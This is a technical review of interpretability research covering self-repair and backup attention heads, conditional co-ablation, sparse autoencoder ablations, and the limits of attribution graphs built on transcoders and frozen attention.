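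Only in the first of these two responses does another part take over. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the second with an early part that adds 1 to a logit and a later part that responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the early part also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. That was always the early part's net contribution, and there is no backup. In Chinchilla, the balance between the two responses shifted with depth. At layer 23 of 32, almost the entire response came from MLP layers that pushed the logit down less.

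Rushing and Nanda studied single heads rather than whole layers, and ordinary training text rather than factual prompts. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit when a head is ablated, minus the change in that head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair on average. The amount varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution, in which case ablating the head raised the correct token's logit.

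Some of it doesn't involve a response from any head or neuron. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains counts for more. If *S* and *S*′ are the factors before and after the ablation, and nothing else responds, the logit changes by

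(*S*/*S*′ − 1) × original logit + (*S*/*S*′) × change in direct effect.

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and the ratio *S*/*S*′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.3 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. They treat the figure as evidence that the mechanism exists, not as a precise measurement, partly because they had to cap the percentages at 0 and 100 to get a usable average.

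This kind of self-repair is a side effect of the ablation, so it is weak evidence of how the model normally works. For one head of Pythia-160M, when the replacement came from other text, the ratio was above 1 on 91% of the tokens where the head contributed most. When the replacement was zero, it was above 1 on all of them. Researchers can reduce the problem by avoiding zero ablation or keeping the scaling factor at its original value.

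Rushing and Nanda also looked at which neurons in the final MLP layer compensated for an ablated head. A few neurons often provided much of the compensation. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the neuron that compensated most made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect on more than 40% of the tokens examined. But which neurons compensated depended on the text. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest compensators on more than 16% of tokens, so a fixed list of compensating neurons would miss much of the effect.

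### Removing the name movers and their backups together

In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (July 2026), Gong, Lu and colleagues measured how far the IOI heads depart from additivity. They ablated the three main name movers and the eight documented backups in GPT-2 small, separately and together. The intact model's logit difference was 2.57 on their prompts.

| Heads set to zero | Sum of separate effects | Joint effect |
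|---|---|---|
| 3 main name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Effects are close to additive within each group but not between the two groups. The joint effect of 1.30 exceeds the sum of the two group effects by 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72. An either-or mechanism produces a large positive term like this between groups, but the match is incomplete because about half of the original logit difference remained even without all eleven heads. Random sets of the same size were approximately additive, although the paper gives no figures for them.

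The direct contributions show how the heads compensate:

| | Intact model | Main name movers ablated |
|---|---|---|
| 3 main name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| Logit difference of the whole model | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The eight backups roughly tripled their contribution, a change of about 1.1. The other 133 heads together changed by slightly more, about 1.2, so the backups explain at most half of the total change. The other heads include the negative name movers, so part of their change may come from weaker opposition to the right name.

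The paper's main contribution is a way to find such backups, which it calls conditional co-ablation. The researcher starts with a set of heads that are known to matter, here the three main name movers. The method then measures each of the other 141 heads twice:

1. Ablate the head in the intact model and measure how much the output changes.
2. Ablate the main name movers, then ablate the head as well, and measure how much further the output changes.
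3. Subtract the first result from the second and rank the heads by the difference.

A backup head scores high because its effect grows when the main heads are removed. A head whose effect is the same with or without the main heads scores about zero, whether that effect is large or absent. The method measures a change in output as the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, weighting each token by its probability in the intact model. A change that shifts all logits equally therefore measures as zero, and changes to very unlikely tokens contribute little.

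Gong and colleagues prove that a comparison of this kind can be necessary. In their example, the output is *q* + (1 − *q*)*b*, where *q* is the main path and *b* is the backup. This expands to the either-or mechanism from the start of this section. While *q* is 1, the backup has no effect on the output and its gradient is zero, so no score based only on the activations, gradients and single ablations of the intact model could distinguish it from a part that does nothing. The proof assumes that the backup is completely inactive while the main path is intact, but real backups usually show some activity before the main path is removed.

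A second proof shows that the change in a head's effect when a set of other heads is removed equals the sum of all the interaction terms that link it to any of the removed heads, including terms for three or four heads. The method computes only this sum, so it can't identify which of the removed heads a backup head was compensating for, and terms with opposite signs can cancel.

In the experiment, a randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The best standard attribution method applied to the intact model reached 66.5%, and the second measurement alone reached 76%. A simpler score, which ranked heads by how closely the size of their output tracked that of the main name movers, reached 93% without ablating anything. Conditional co-ablation placed half of the eight documented backups in its top eight. The result depended on removing the name movers specifically.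 Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random triples of heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in the effects of removing them. When they removed these triples instead, backups ranked above other heads only about 40% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Keeping the normalisation at its original scale raised the main result from 94% to 98%, so rescaling can't explain that result.

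One objection is that the test is partly circular, because Wang and colleagues had identified the backups by ablating the name movers and seeing what changed. Gong and colleagues therefore used the intact model alone to build a second list of heads that attend to the right name and can copy it but normally contribute little. The method performed just as well on this list, though the list has only five heads, three of which were already documented as backups.

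They also tested whether the heads it found do the repairing. After removing the main name movers, they held the top eight heads at their original outputs so they couldn't respond. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 when they held the documented backups fixed and 0.27 for random heads. In a less convincing test, they ablated the main name movers plus the eight selected heads and compared the result, prompt by prompt, with ablating the documented backups. The logit differences were 0.99 apart on average, which the paper presents as a close match. With eight random heads, the average gap was 1.24, so the selected heads were only moderately better on this measure. They were clearly better on a comparison of the full output distributions.

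### How far the IOI result carries

Researchers have documented backups only for this one task in GPT-2 small, so the other tests are indirect. Gong and colleagues tested whether a head's score predicted how much repair it did on new prompts, using four types of head in GPT-2 small and three prompt templates for each. The rank correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 cases but averaged only 0.12. So the method detects something beyond the name movers, but it predicts the amount of repair poorly.

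They then tried the method on eight other models with up to 8 billion parameters. In each, they ablated four induction heads, which help a model continue a sequence it has seen before, along with ten more heads chosen by the method. In all eight models, this did more damage than ablating the induction heads with ten random heads. But choosing the ten heads with the largest ordinary ablation effects did more damage than the method in three of the models, and a version of the gradient method AtP* did slightly more on average. So far, the method has shown a large advantage over standard attribution methods only on IOI.

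The 1.30 also needs some care because it comes from zero ablation, which changes the length of the residual stream more than other replacements do. The checks with fixed normalisation and other replacement values concern the ranking of the heads, not these totals. The researcher also has to supply the main heads in advance. Supplying one of the three name movers was enough, but adding four unrelated heads to the set lowered the score from 94% to 74%.

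### Fifteen features and the question of necessity

A study from May 2026 seems to show even more redundancy, this time among features. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-2 small's residual stream at layer 9, at the last token of IOI prompts. A sparse autoencoder is a dictionary that reconstructs an activation from a small number of active features. For each of the 16 names in the prompts, he found a feature that was much more active when that name was the right answer than when it was the wrong one. He then ablated the most selective features, up to fifteen at once:

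| Features ablated | Mean logit difference | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.71 | 100% |
| 1 | 3.60 | 98.4% |
| 5 | 3.47 | 98.4% |
| 10 | 3.32 | 98.4% |
| 15 | 3.33 | 98.4% |

Munigety concludes that the features contribute to the right answer without being necessary for it, and that the network has redundant pathways. The first conclusion follows from the table, but the second needs more evidence because the features are specific to names. If the right answer is "Mary", the features for "Tom" and "Jane" contribute little, so removing all fifteen features probably removes only about one relevant feature per prompt.

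A rough calculation supports this reading. Ablating a single feature lowered the logit difference by about 0.67 on prompts with its own name and hardly at all on others. The ten most selective features belong to ten different names. If the 16 names are equally common and the effects are additive, ablating all ten should lower the average by 10/16 × 0.67, or about 0.42. The measured fall was 0.39, which is close enough to the prediction that no compensation is needed to explain it. Ablating the next five features as well made no further difference. Their effects may be small, or they may overlap with those of the first ten.

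The share of correct answers is also an insensitive measure here, because an average lead of 3.71 can shrink by 0.67 without changing which name comes first. A part may therefore contribute substantially to an answer without being necessary for it, even if no other part replaces it.

The missing information could also be elsewhere. The fifteen features account for only 31% of the variance in the activation, while the full dictionary accounts for 99.7%, so the remaining features may also carry the name. Heads in later layers can still copy the name from its original position in the prompt, which the ablation doesn't affect. To test for redundancy, a researcher would need to choose prompts with one correct name, remove everything that seems to carry that name, and compare the joint effect with the separate effects. Munigety acknowledges that the model, the task and the dictionary are all small.

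### When a sum is good enough

The best argument for linear summaries is that the residual stream is a sum. McGrath and colleagues show from the model's equations that the direct effects of all the parts add up exactly to the logit if the final scaling factor stays fixed. Adding these effects is therefore a correct way to identify which parts produced the answer on a given run, and backup behavior cannot invalidate the result because nothing is ablated in that run. An attribution graph extends this sum to earlier steps by freezing the attention patterns. The shares become unreliable when they are used to predict what would happen without a part. In the intact model, the three main name movers contribute 2.52 of the logit difference of 2.57, but removing them lowers the difference by only 0.28.

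For many sets of parts, the effect of removing them together is also close to the sum of their separate effects. This was true of the random heads, the main name movers alone and the backups alone. In Chinchilla, ablating one attention layer left the direct effects of most later attention layers almost unchanged. Strong interactions may therefore be concentrated in a few groups of parts. If so, a linear summary would be a reasonable first description of the rest.

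Rushing and Nanda add that a circuit search only has to determine whether a part belongs in the circuit. A few parts matter far more than the others, so even if their effects were greatly underestimated, they would often remain above the threshold. They warn that borderline parts can still be misclassified, and that self-repair may be complete on some narrow tasks. The name movers come close to complete self-repair. Ablating them one at a time has an average effect of 0.1, although each contributes 0.84 directly on average. A search using zero ablation could easily discard heads that produce most of the answer.

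A simple check is to remove the whole set at once and compare the effect with the sum of the separate effects. This requires only one more run per prompt. If the two differ, the separate scores can't serve as shares of the set's effect. If they agree, interactions may still be present. Suppose a model's output is the sum of contributions from two pairs of parts. The first pair contributes 1 if either part is present, and the second contributes 1 only if both are. Removing the parts one at a time gives effects of 0, 0, 1 and 1, which add up to 2, and removing all four also lowers the output by 2. The set looks additive although neither pair is. Splitting the set into groups with different supposed roles and removing each group separately reduces the risk of missing such interactions. With the IOI heads, this method showed that nearly all of the interaction lies between the main heads and the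 backups.

Averages over prompts can hide interactions in the same way. If two heads can substitute for each other on half the prompts but depend on each other on the rest, their interaction term can average to zero. A researcher who suspects this should calculate the term for each prompt before averaging.

Whether the extra measurements are worthwhile depends on the claim. Listing the parts that produced an answer doesn't require them. To show that the model can't do something without a certain head, a researcher only needs to remove that head and test the model on the prompts in question. It is harder to show that a part is irrelevant, or that a circuit contains everything that can produce a behaviour. A part with no effect in the intact model may be a backup, so the researcher also has to test it after removing the parts that normally produce the behaviour. Gong and colleagues point out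 that this matters for audits, because someone may appear to have removed a behaviour from a model while other parts can still produce it.

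## What a linear attribution graph leaves out

The edges of an attribution graph add up exactly because the researcher holds the attention patterns, the normalisation and the transcoder's errors constant at their values for the prompt under study. The graph therefore doesn't show how those values arose, or how they would change if something else in the model did. It also omits features that are inactive on the prompt, and pruning removes most of the active ones.

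### From transcoder to edges

Each transcoder feature has an encoder vector, which determines what it responds to, and a set of decoder vectors, which determine what it writes. The feature's pre-activation is the dot product of its encoder vector with the residual stream at its layer and token position. The feature's activation equals the pre-activation if the pre-activation exceeds a threshold, and is zero otherwise. An active feature adds its decoder vectors, scaled by its activation, to the MLP outputs of its own layer and later ones.

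Ameisen and colleagues build the local replacement model in four steps:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and save every MLP output, attention pattern and normalisation factor.
2. Replace each MLP output with the sum of what the active features write there.
3. Add back whatever is missing. If the true value is 10 and the features supply 8, an error node supplies the other 2.
4. Fix the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their saved values.

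The only nonlinear steps left are the features' own thresholds. What one feature writes can now reach another in two ways. It can stay in the residual stream, or attention heads can carry it, and a head with a fixed pattern simply multiplies what it carries by a fixed weight and a fixed matrix. The weight *w* from a source feature *s* to a target feature *t* is the sum over all these routes, including chains of several heads. The edge is

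*A*(*s* → *t*) = *a*(*s*) · *w*(*s* → *t*),

where *a*(*s*) is the source's activation. Suppose the source has an activation of 2. Its output matches the target's encoder with a strength of 0.3 along the stream, and with a strength of 0.5 by way of a head that puts 40% of its attention on the source's position. Then *w* is 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the edge is 1.

The residual stream at the target's position is a sum of terms, each tracing back to an input token, an active feature or an error node. The dot product with the target's encoder is linear, so the target's pre-activation is exactly the sum of its incoming edges. For example, if those edges are 1.0 from one feature, −0.4 from another, 0.7 from a token and 0.2 from an error node, the pre-activation is 1.5.

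*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) pointed out that transcoders and fixed attention together give a strictly linear graph without approximating any nonlinear function. This avoids the saturation errors of attribution patching.

### A match that cannot fail

The local replacement model would match the original model exactly with any transcoder, so the match isn't evidence that the features are right. Even if a transcoder had no features, the error nodes would supply every MLP output.

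The local replacement model also stops matching the original model as soon as anything changes. In the third step above, the MLP output was 10, with 8 from features and 2 from the error node. If a researcher suppresses an earlier feature, the original model's output might fall to 6 and the features' share to 7. The local replacement model would still add the old error of 2 and give 9 instead of 6. Ameisen and colleagues compare their construction to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and diverges further away.

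Fixed normalisation has a similar effect. Suppose the residual stream carries a signal of 3 towards the target, and the model divides the stream by 1.5, so the target receives 2. Another feature writes in a direction the target doesn't respond to, so its edge to the target is 0, but it makes the stream vector longer and so increases the divisor. Without that feature, the model would divide by only 1.2, and the target would receive 2.5.

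A more demanding test leaves out the errors and lets attention respond. Ameisen and colleagues did this for an 18-layer research model, using a transcoder with 10 million features. The top next token matched the original model's on 50% of prompts. To exclude trivial cases, they used only prompts where the original model predicted the right token but gave it a probability below 80%. The 50% therefore doesn't apply to ordinary text, which contains many easy tokens, or to cases where the original model was wrong.

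Cross-layer features can also change the steps a graph shows. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer had a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder replaced the chain with features in layer 1. This makes a graph much easier to read and reduces the risk that one missing link breaks the path. But the layer-by-layer graph also had Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening each other in turn, and the cross-layer graph doesn't show this. If the original model works this way, the cross-layer graph is wrong about how the model gets to "Denmark".

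### Why the model looked there

The most serious omission concerns attention. Suppose a source feature writes a value of 1 at an early token, and a single head carries it to the target with an attention weight of 0.9. A second feature, at the target's position, raised that weight from 0.1 by making the head attend to the early token.

| Feature | Edge to the target | Target's input without it | Fall in the target |
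|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Second feature | 0 | 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 | 0.8 |

The second feature has an edge of 0 because the head doesn't carry anything that the feature writes, but removing the feature does almost as much damage as removing the source. Comparing the sum of the target's edges with its input wouldn't reveal this, since both are 0.9. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the same algorithm, states that the direct effects are exact but don't include a feature's effect on the attention patterns.

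Ameisen and colleagues give two examples from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the first of which is induction. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The graph has strong edges from "Sally" features on the earlier token to "say Sally" features and to the output. It shows that the model output "Sally" because "Sally" was in the text. It doesn't show why the model attended to that word rather than another, which is the whole mechanism. Studies of attention heads had explained induction in much smaller models years earlier, so the researchers concede that their method could count as a regression in this case.

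The second example is a multiple-choice question about the year in which World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traces the answer "B" to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but omits the step in which the model recognises 1945 as correct. The researchers manually found three features that are active on correct options, and interventions showed that these features were crucial. However, their account of how the features direct attention was largely conjecture.

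The researchers say that the graphs are "essentially useless" in many cases like these. The same problem appears in a milder form even in a successful graph. The 18-layer model was asked to complete the acronym for the National Digital Analytics Group, with the N already in the prompt. It wrote "DAG", and the word "National" had almost no influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that the word mainly affects which tokens the attention heads attend to.

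They defend freezing attention on the grounds that it divides a hard problem into two easier ones: what moves between tokens, given where the heads attend, and why the heads attend there. They chose case studies in which the first question was the interesting one. That is a sound reason to trust those cases, but a reader can't always tell from a finished graph which question matters. The perturbation experiments in the same paper don't show this either, because they also kept attention at its original values. In the toy case, such an experiment would confirm the edge weight of 0.

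Using neurons instead of transcoder features doesn't help. The neuron graphs of Arora and colleagues have no reconstruction errors, but the method stops gradients through the paths that determine attention, so the second feature would again receive no attribution.

### Error nodes

An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so every path traced back to one ends there, at a node with no label. How much this matters depends on how well the transcoder reconstructs the MLP outputs. Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%, with 88 features active per token on average. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model in most of the published case studies, the error was 21.7%, with 235 active features.

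These are averages, and the results for a single prompt can be far worse. In one example, a user asks Haiku for a macro that searches for passwords, disguising the request with scrambled spelling and capitals, and Haiku refuses. Features related to refusal are active where its reply begins, but almost every node on the disguised words is an error node, so the graph can't be used to trace how the model recognised the request.

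The researchers don't find this failure surprising, because the text is unlike the transcoder's training data. It is still a problem for safety work, which often concerns unusual inputs. Larger transcoders reduce the errors, but with diminishing returns.

Two scores measure how much of a graph the errors take up. Completeness is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from tokens and features rather than errors, with more weight given to the inputs of influential nodes. The replacement score is stricter and counts only influence that leads back to the prompt's tokens. If features explain 80% of the input at each of three steps, only 0.8³, or 51%, of the influence leads back to the tokens. For a prompt ending in "Examiner interviews are available via", with "telephone" as the answer, the graph had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With a separate transcoder for each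 layer, completeness was 0.78, but the replacement score was only 0.37.

The missing attention doesn't affect either score. In the toy case above, the target's only input comes from a feature, so that part of the graph would count as fully complete.

### Features that stay off

Comparing prompts about Michael Jordan and the unknown Michael Batkin showed that Haiku answers some questions because its "can't answer" features are inactive. A graph of a single prompt can't reveal this because it has no nodes for inactive features. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "can't answer" feature gets 3 from features that are active whenever a user asks something, and −4 from a "known answer" feature. Its pre-activation is −1, so it stays off, and the graph omits both the feature and the −4 edge. Without the "known answer" feature, the pre-activation would be 3 and the model might decline to answer.

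Once the researcher has found such a feature, the edge formula applies to it as usual. The hard part is finding it.

A possible way out is to ignore individual prompts and look at how strongly features are connected in general. For the direct route through the residual stream, this connection is a fixed number, the dot product of one feature's decoder vectors with the other's encoder vector. Ameisen and colleagues call it a virtual weight. Since millions of features share the same stream, however, many pairs have large virtual weights by accident and are never active on the same text. To filter these out, the researchers multiply the virtual weight *V* from feature *i* to feature *j* by a measure of how often the two are active together:

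E[*a*(*i*) · *a*(*j*)] / E[*a*(*j*)] × *V*(*i* → *j*).

Filtering connections by the average product of the two features' activations made the connections of a "say a game name" feature much easier to interpret. But if the "known answer" feature always switches off the "can't answer" feature, the two are never active together. Their average product is then zero, and the filter removes a strong inhibitory connection as if it were accidental. The researchers acknowledge that the measure handles inhibition poorly.

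### The influence score and pruning

The pruning algorithm ranks the nodes by an influence score, which Ameisen and colleagues calculate in three steps. They take the absolute value of every edge. They divide the edges entering each node by their total, so that these sum to 1. Then they multiply the resulting values along each path from a node to the output and add up the products for all paths. In matrix form, if *N* contains the normalised edges, then *N*² covers all paths of two edges, *N*³ all paths of three, and the influence of every node on every other is

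*B* = *N* + *N*² + *N*³ + … = (*I* − *N*)⁻¹ − *I*,

where *I* is the identity matrix. If the graph has several candidate outputs, the score is an average weighted by their probabilities.

By default, the algorithm keeps the highest-ranked nodes that together account for 80% of the total influence, and then the edges that account for 98% of what remains. This typically cuts the number of edges about 500-fold. The researchers describe the thresholds as arbitrary, a compromise between keeping important paths and keeping the graph small enough to read. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) uses 80% for features and 95% for edges, while *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* traces back from at most 7,500 feature nodes, partly because larger graphs don't fit well in memory.

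For one acronym prompt, Ameisen and colleagues show what different node thresholds cost. Pruned nodes count as errors here:

| Threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

The researchers give no score for this graph before pruning, so the closest available comparison is the lightest pruning setting. Moving from that setting to the default removes about three-quarters of the nodes and lowers completeness by a fifth. At the default, 30% of the weighted input comes from errors or pruned nodes. The diagrams in the published case studies are smaller still, because researchers select supernodes by hand and leave out necessary but uninteresting ones, such as features for "this is a math problem" when the prompt is a sum. They did not measure the completeness of these final diagrams.

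Taking absolute values has a less obvious drawback. Suppose feature U adds 4 to an output's logit, V subtracts 3 and W adds 3. A fourth feature, S, is the only input to both U and V, and affects the logit only through them. The absolute values of the edges into the logit sum to 10, so U gets an influence of 0.4, and V and W get 0.3 each. S gets 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7.

| Feature | Influence | Fall in the logit when removed |
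|---|---|---|
| S | 0.7 | 4 − 3 = 1 |
| U | 0.4 | 4 |
| V | 0.3 | −3 |
| W | 0.3 | 3 |

S ranks first although removing it changes the logit least, because its two paths mostly cancel and the score adds them as if they pushed the logit in the same direction. Pruning can then hide the cancellation. The four influences sum to 1.7, and 80% of that is 1.36. S and U together have 1.1, and the algorithm keeps only those two because a third feature would bring the total to 1.4, which is over the limit. The pruned graph shows S raising the logit by 4 through U, although its net effect is 1. It omits the opposing path through V, and it also omits W, which has three times the net effect of S.

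Signed values would rank S correctly here. But if its two paths cancelled completely, its signed score would be zero, and pruning would remove a feature that strongly affects two parts of the computation. The unsigned score is a defensible way to decide what to inspect, and in tests on 20 prompts it predicted the effects of ablating features better than direct edges did. But it is a poor estimate of how much the output would change. Estimating that requires the signed edges of the unpruned graph.

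### Attributing attention to pairs of features

The main attempt to put attention back came four months after the original papers, from the same company. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, start from the same attention score as Franco and colleagues, *x*_d · Ω · *x*_s. They train sparse autoencoders on the residual stream, so that *x*_d and *x*_s each become a sum of features, a bias and an error. Multiplying out gives one term for every pair of features:

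score = Σ *a*(*i*) · *b*(*j*) · (*u*_i · Ω · *v*_j) + terms containing a bias or an error,

where *a*(*i*) and *b*(*j*) are the features' activations at the two positions and *u*_i and *v*_j are their directions. The terms add up exactly to the score, and the researcher lists them by size.

In the toy case, suppose the head splits its attention between the source's token and one other. An attention weight of 0.9 on the source's token means it scores 2.2 higher than the other, and a weight of 0.1 means it scores 2.2 lower. If the second feature works by matching some feature on the source's token, that pair contributes the difference, 4.4, to the score and goes to the top of the list, whereas the original graph gave the second feature 0.

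The researchers returned to the Aunt Sally example and found that the heads that carry "Sally" to the end of the prompt combine two searches, one for any name and one for the names of aunts and uncles. When they removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features on "Sally" from only the attention calculation in the relevant heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. They had to do this in roughly 3–10% of all heads. When they froze attention in the remaining heads, less than half as many were enough, which suggests that other heads normally compensate, much as the backup name movers do in GPT-2 small.

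On the question about World War II, the new lists supported the earlier conjecture. The heads generally tend to attend to tokens with "correct answer" features, and do so more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Moving these features from option B to A or C changed the model's choice. How the features become active on "1945" remained unclear because error nodes prevented further tracing.

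In a third example, Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. The researchers found no clear evidence that it recalls the colour of bananas and compares it with the stated one, as they had expected. Broadly similar banana features fed into the answer in both cases, but different attention heads carried them. Some heads attend to "banana" when the stated colour fits, and others when it doesn't. Swapping "yellow" for "red" in the input to these heads' attention was enough to turn "Yes" into "No". An ordinary attribution graph adds all heads together in each edge, so it could not have shown that different heads were involved.

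### What the repair costs

The most obvious difficulty is the number of feature pairs. With 100 active features at each position, a single attention head has 10,000 pairs for each combination of positions it compares. A 20-token prompt has 210 such combinations, so one head has 2.1 million pairs. Most have a tiny effect, but a person or program has to find the ones that don't.

The researcher also has to know which heads to examine, which is difficult because a transcoder edge can pass through a different chain of heads for every combination of layers. In GPT-2 small, with 12 heads per layer and the option of skipping each layer, there are 13⁵, or about 371,000, routes between features five layers apart, not counting token positions. Kamath and colleagues avoid this problem by placing features at every layer, so that an edge never spans more than one. Each head's contribution to an edge is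 then a separate term that they can calculate directly.

But these features come from sparse autoencoders, which describe the residual stream, whereas transcoders replace the MLP blocks. Edges that pass through an MLP block are therefore gradient estimates again, and the researchers warn that such edges may be hard to interpret or may hold only very close to the original prompt. The new graph includes an account of attention but loses the exact linearity that the original graph got by freezing attention. The researchers had tried two designs that keep transcoders and add trained features for the attention layers, but errors accumulated from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graphs.

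Explaining a token's score also doesn't fully explain its attention weight, because the weight depends on the other tokens' scores too. Suppose the second feature in the toy case had lowered the other token's score by 4.4 and left the score of the source's token unchanged. The attention weights would be the same, but the list for the source's token wouldn't contain the second feature. The researcher would have to look at the other token's list, and a long prompt has many other tokens. Kamath and colleagues have the scores for all positions but no automatic way of finding the inhibition that matters. They also left out positional information, which a model would need in order to attend to the most recently mentioned of several aunts.

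All this evidence comes from a few case studies in one model. It shows that some graphs that explained nothing can become informative, and the interventions on attention are good evidence for the mechanisms in those cases. The researchers don't report a success rate across prompts, so it's unclear how much the method improves on the original estimate of satisfying insight for about a quarter of prompts.

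### Other ways to handle attention

ACC++, the single-pass tracing method of Franco and colleagues, accounts for the competition between tokens and has no reconstruction errors, but its signals are harder to label. The researchers had a language model describe each signal, then tested whether a judge model matched the description to texts where the signal was strong more often than to random texts. On IOI prompts, 63% of signals passed in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three models. Passing shows only that a description fits the strong-signal texts better than random ones.

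*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) also studies the space in which an attention head compares tokens. It splits this space into a few low-rank components that people can interpret. Attention between two tokens is high when they align within one of these components. This could reduce the long list of feature pairs to a manageable number of themes.

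Another group of researchers replaces the attention layers as well as the MLP blocks. Their replacement for attention, Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention), consists of many small attention units, only a few of which are active at once. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) combined Lorsa with transcoders in a two-layer model and obtained a clear graph of induction, where the original method had failed. The model was too weak to show more interesting behavior. Training Lorsa also left a substantial fraction of its parameters unused. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) traced part of this problem to the random starting values, and sharply reduced the number of unused parameters by starting each unit in the directions that the original attention head uses.

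In April 2026, OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University, extended the approach to a larger model by releasing Lorsa units and transcoders for Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B, according to Neuronpedia's *Qwen3-1.7B* page. Anyone can now generate graphs with both kinds of node on the site, as Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* explains. These graphs approximate two parts of the model rather than one, so their error nodes deserve at least as much attention as those in a transcoder-only graph.

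A more radical option is to change the model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains GPT-2 further so that its heads attend to far fewer tokens. Accounting for 90% of the attribution between features took 16.1 times fewer token pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads in the sparse model than in the original. This leaves much less to explain. It also saves computation, because connections that are switched off have an attribution of exactly zero. But the resulting graphs describe the retrained model. To use them to explain an answer from the original, a researcher would still have to show that both models reach it in the same way.

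## Whether features are stable building blocks

A researcher can learn about other prompts from an attribution graph of one prompt only if the graph's parts mean the same thing in those prompts. Under this compositional assumption, parts that keep their meaning across contexts and combine by simple rules can explain a model's behaviour. For transcoder features, the rule is that each feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total exceeds a threshold.

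Researchers often pair the claim that features are stable building blocks with two others, but each can be true without the rest. The first is that every concept corresponds to a direction in the model's activations. This doesn't guarantee stable meanings, because a model could have a direction for "digital" that plays a different role in every sentence. The second is that effects add. On the Dallas prompt, producing "Austin" requires both "Texas" and "capital", so the effects of removing them don't add. Both may still keep their meanings everywhere, and "both needed" is a simple rule. Conversely, the direct effects of attention heads on a logit add up whether or not any head has a consistent role.

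### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting occurs when a dictionary covers one concept with several narrower features. For example, a small dictionary might have a single feature for legal language, while a larger one might have separate features for contracts, trials and statutes. In feature absorption, a narrow feature replaces a general feature in some of the cases the general feature would otherwise cover. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for US cities except New York and Los Angeles.

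Training encourages absorption because it penalises activity. Suppose the right output for "New York" is the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for "US city" and one for "New York". If the penalty is the total length of the vectors that the features write, two separate features incur a penalty of 2. A single New York feature that writes both directions produces the same output, a vector of length √2, for a penalty of about 1.41. The general "US city" feature then stays off for New York. As a result, the graph of a prompt about Chicago would include a "US city" node that is missing from the graph of the same prompt about New York, even if the model treats the two cities identically.

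To see how specific their features were, Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". A true "say 'during'" feature would be active on all twelve, but every feature they found was active on only some. Features also seemed to become less general as the transcoder grew. They suggest that each feature may represent a different kind of context that calls for the word. A smaller transcoder might have more general features, but it would capture less of the computation.

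The test is small, with only twelve prompts for one word, and its result is more about the transcoder's dictionary than about the model. The model computes the logit for "during" from one fixed direction in its final residual stream, so the twelve prompts have that direction in common, but the transcoder has no single feature for it.

Several groups have proposed dictionaries with more than one level of generality. In "Matryoshka" autoencoders, a small first set of features has to roughly reconstruct the activation on its own, and each larger set has to reconstruct it more accurately, so the earliest features have to be general. Ameisen and colleagues think such designs may help, but for now they group features by hand.

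### What supernodes repair and what they add

A supernode groups the features that a single concept has been split into, such as the three features for "digital" in the acronym prompt. Ameisen and colleagues want its members to strengthen one another and to push later nodes in the same direction.

Grouping features into supernodes also changes the edge weights in the graph. The edge between two supernodes is an average over the target's features, weighted by the fraction of each feature's input that comes from outside its own group. Suppose a target supernode has two features. One gets 80% of its input from outside the group and 50% from the source supernode, while the other gets 20% from outside and 10% from the source. The edge is (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1) / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.42, compared with 0.30 for a plain average. Moving a feature to another supernode can therefore strengthen or weaken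 an edge without any change in the model.

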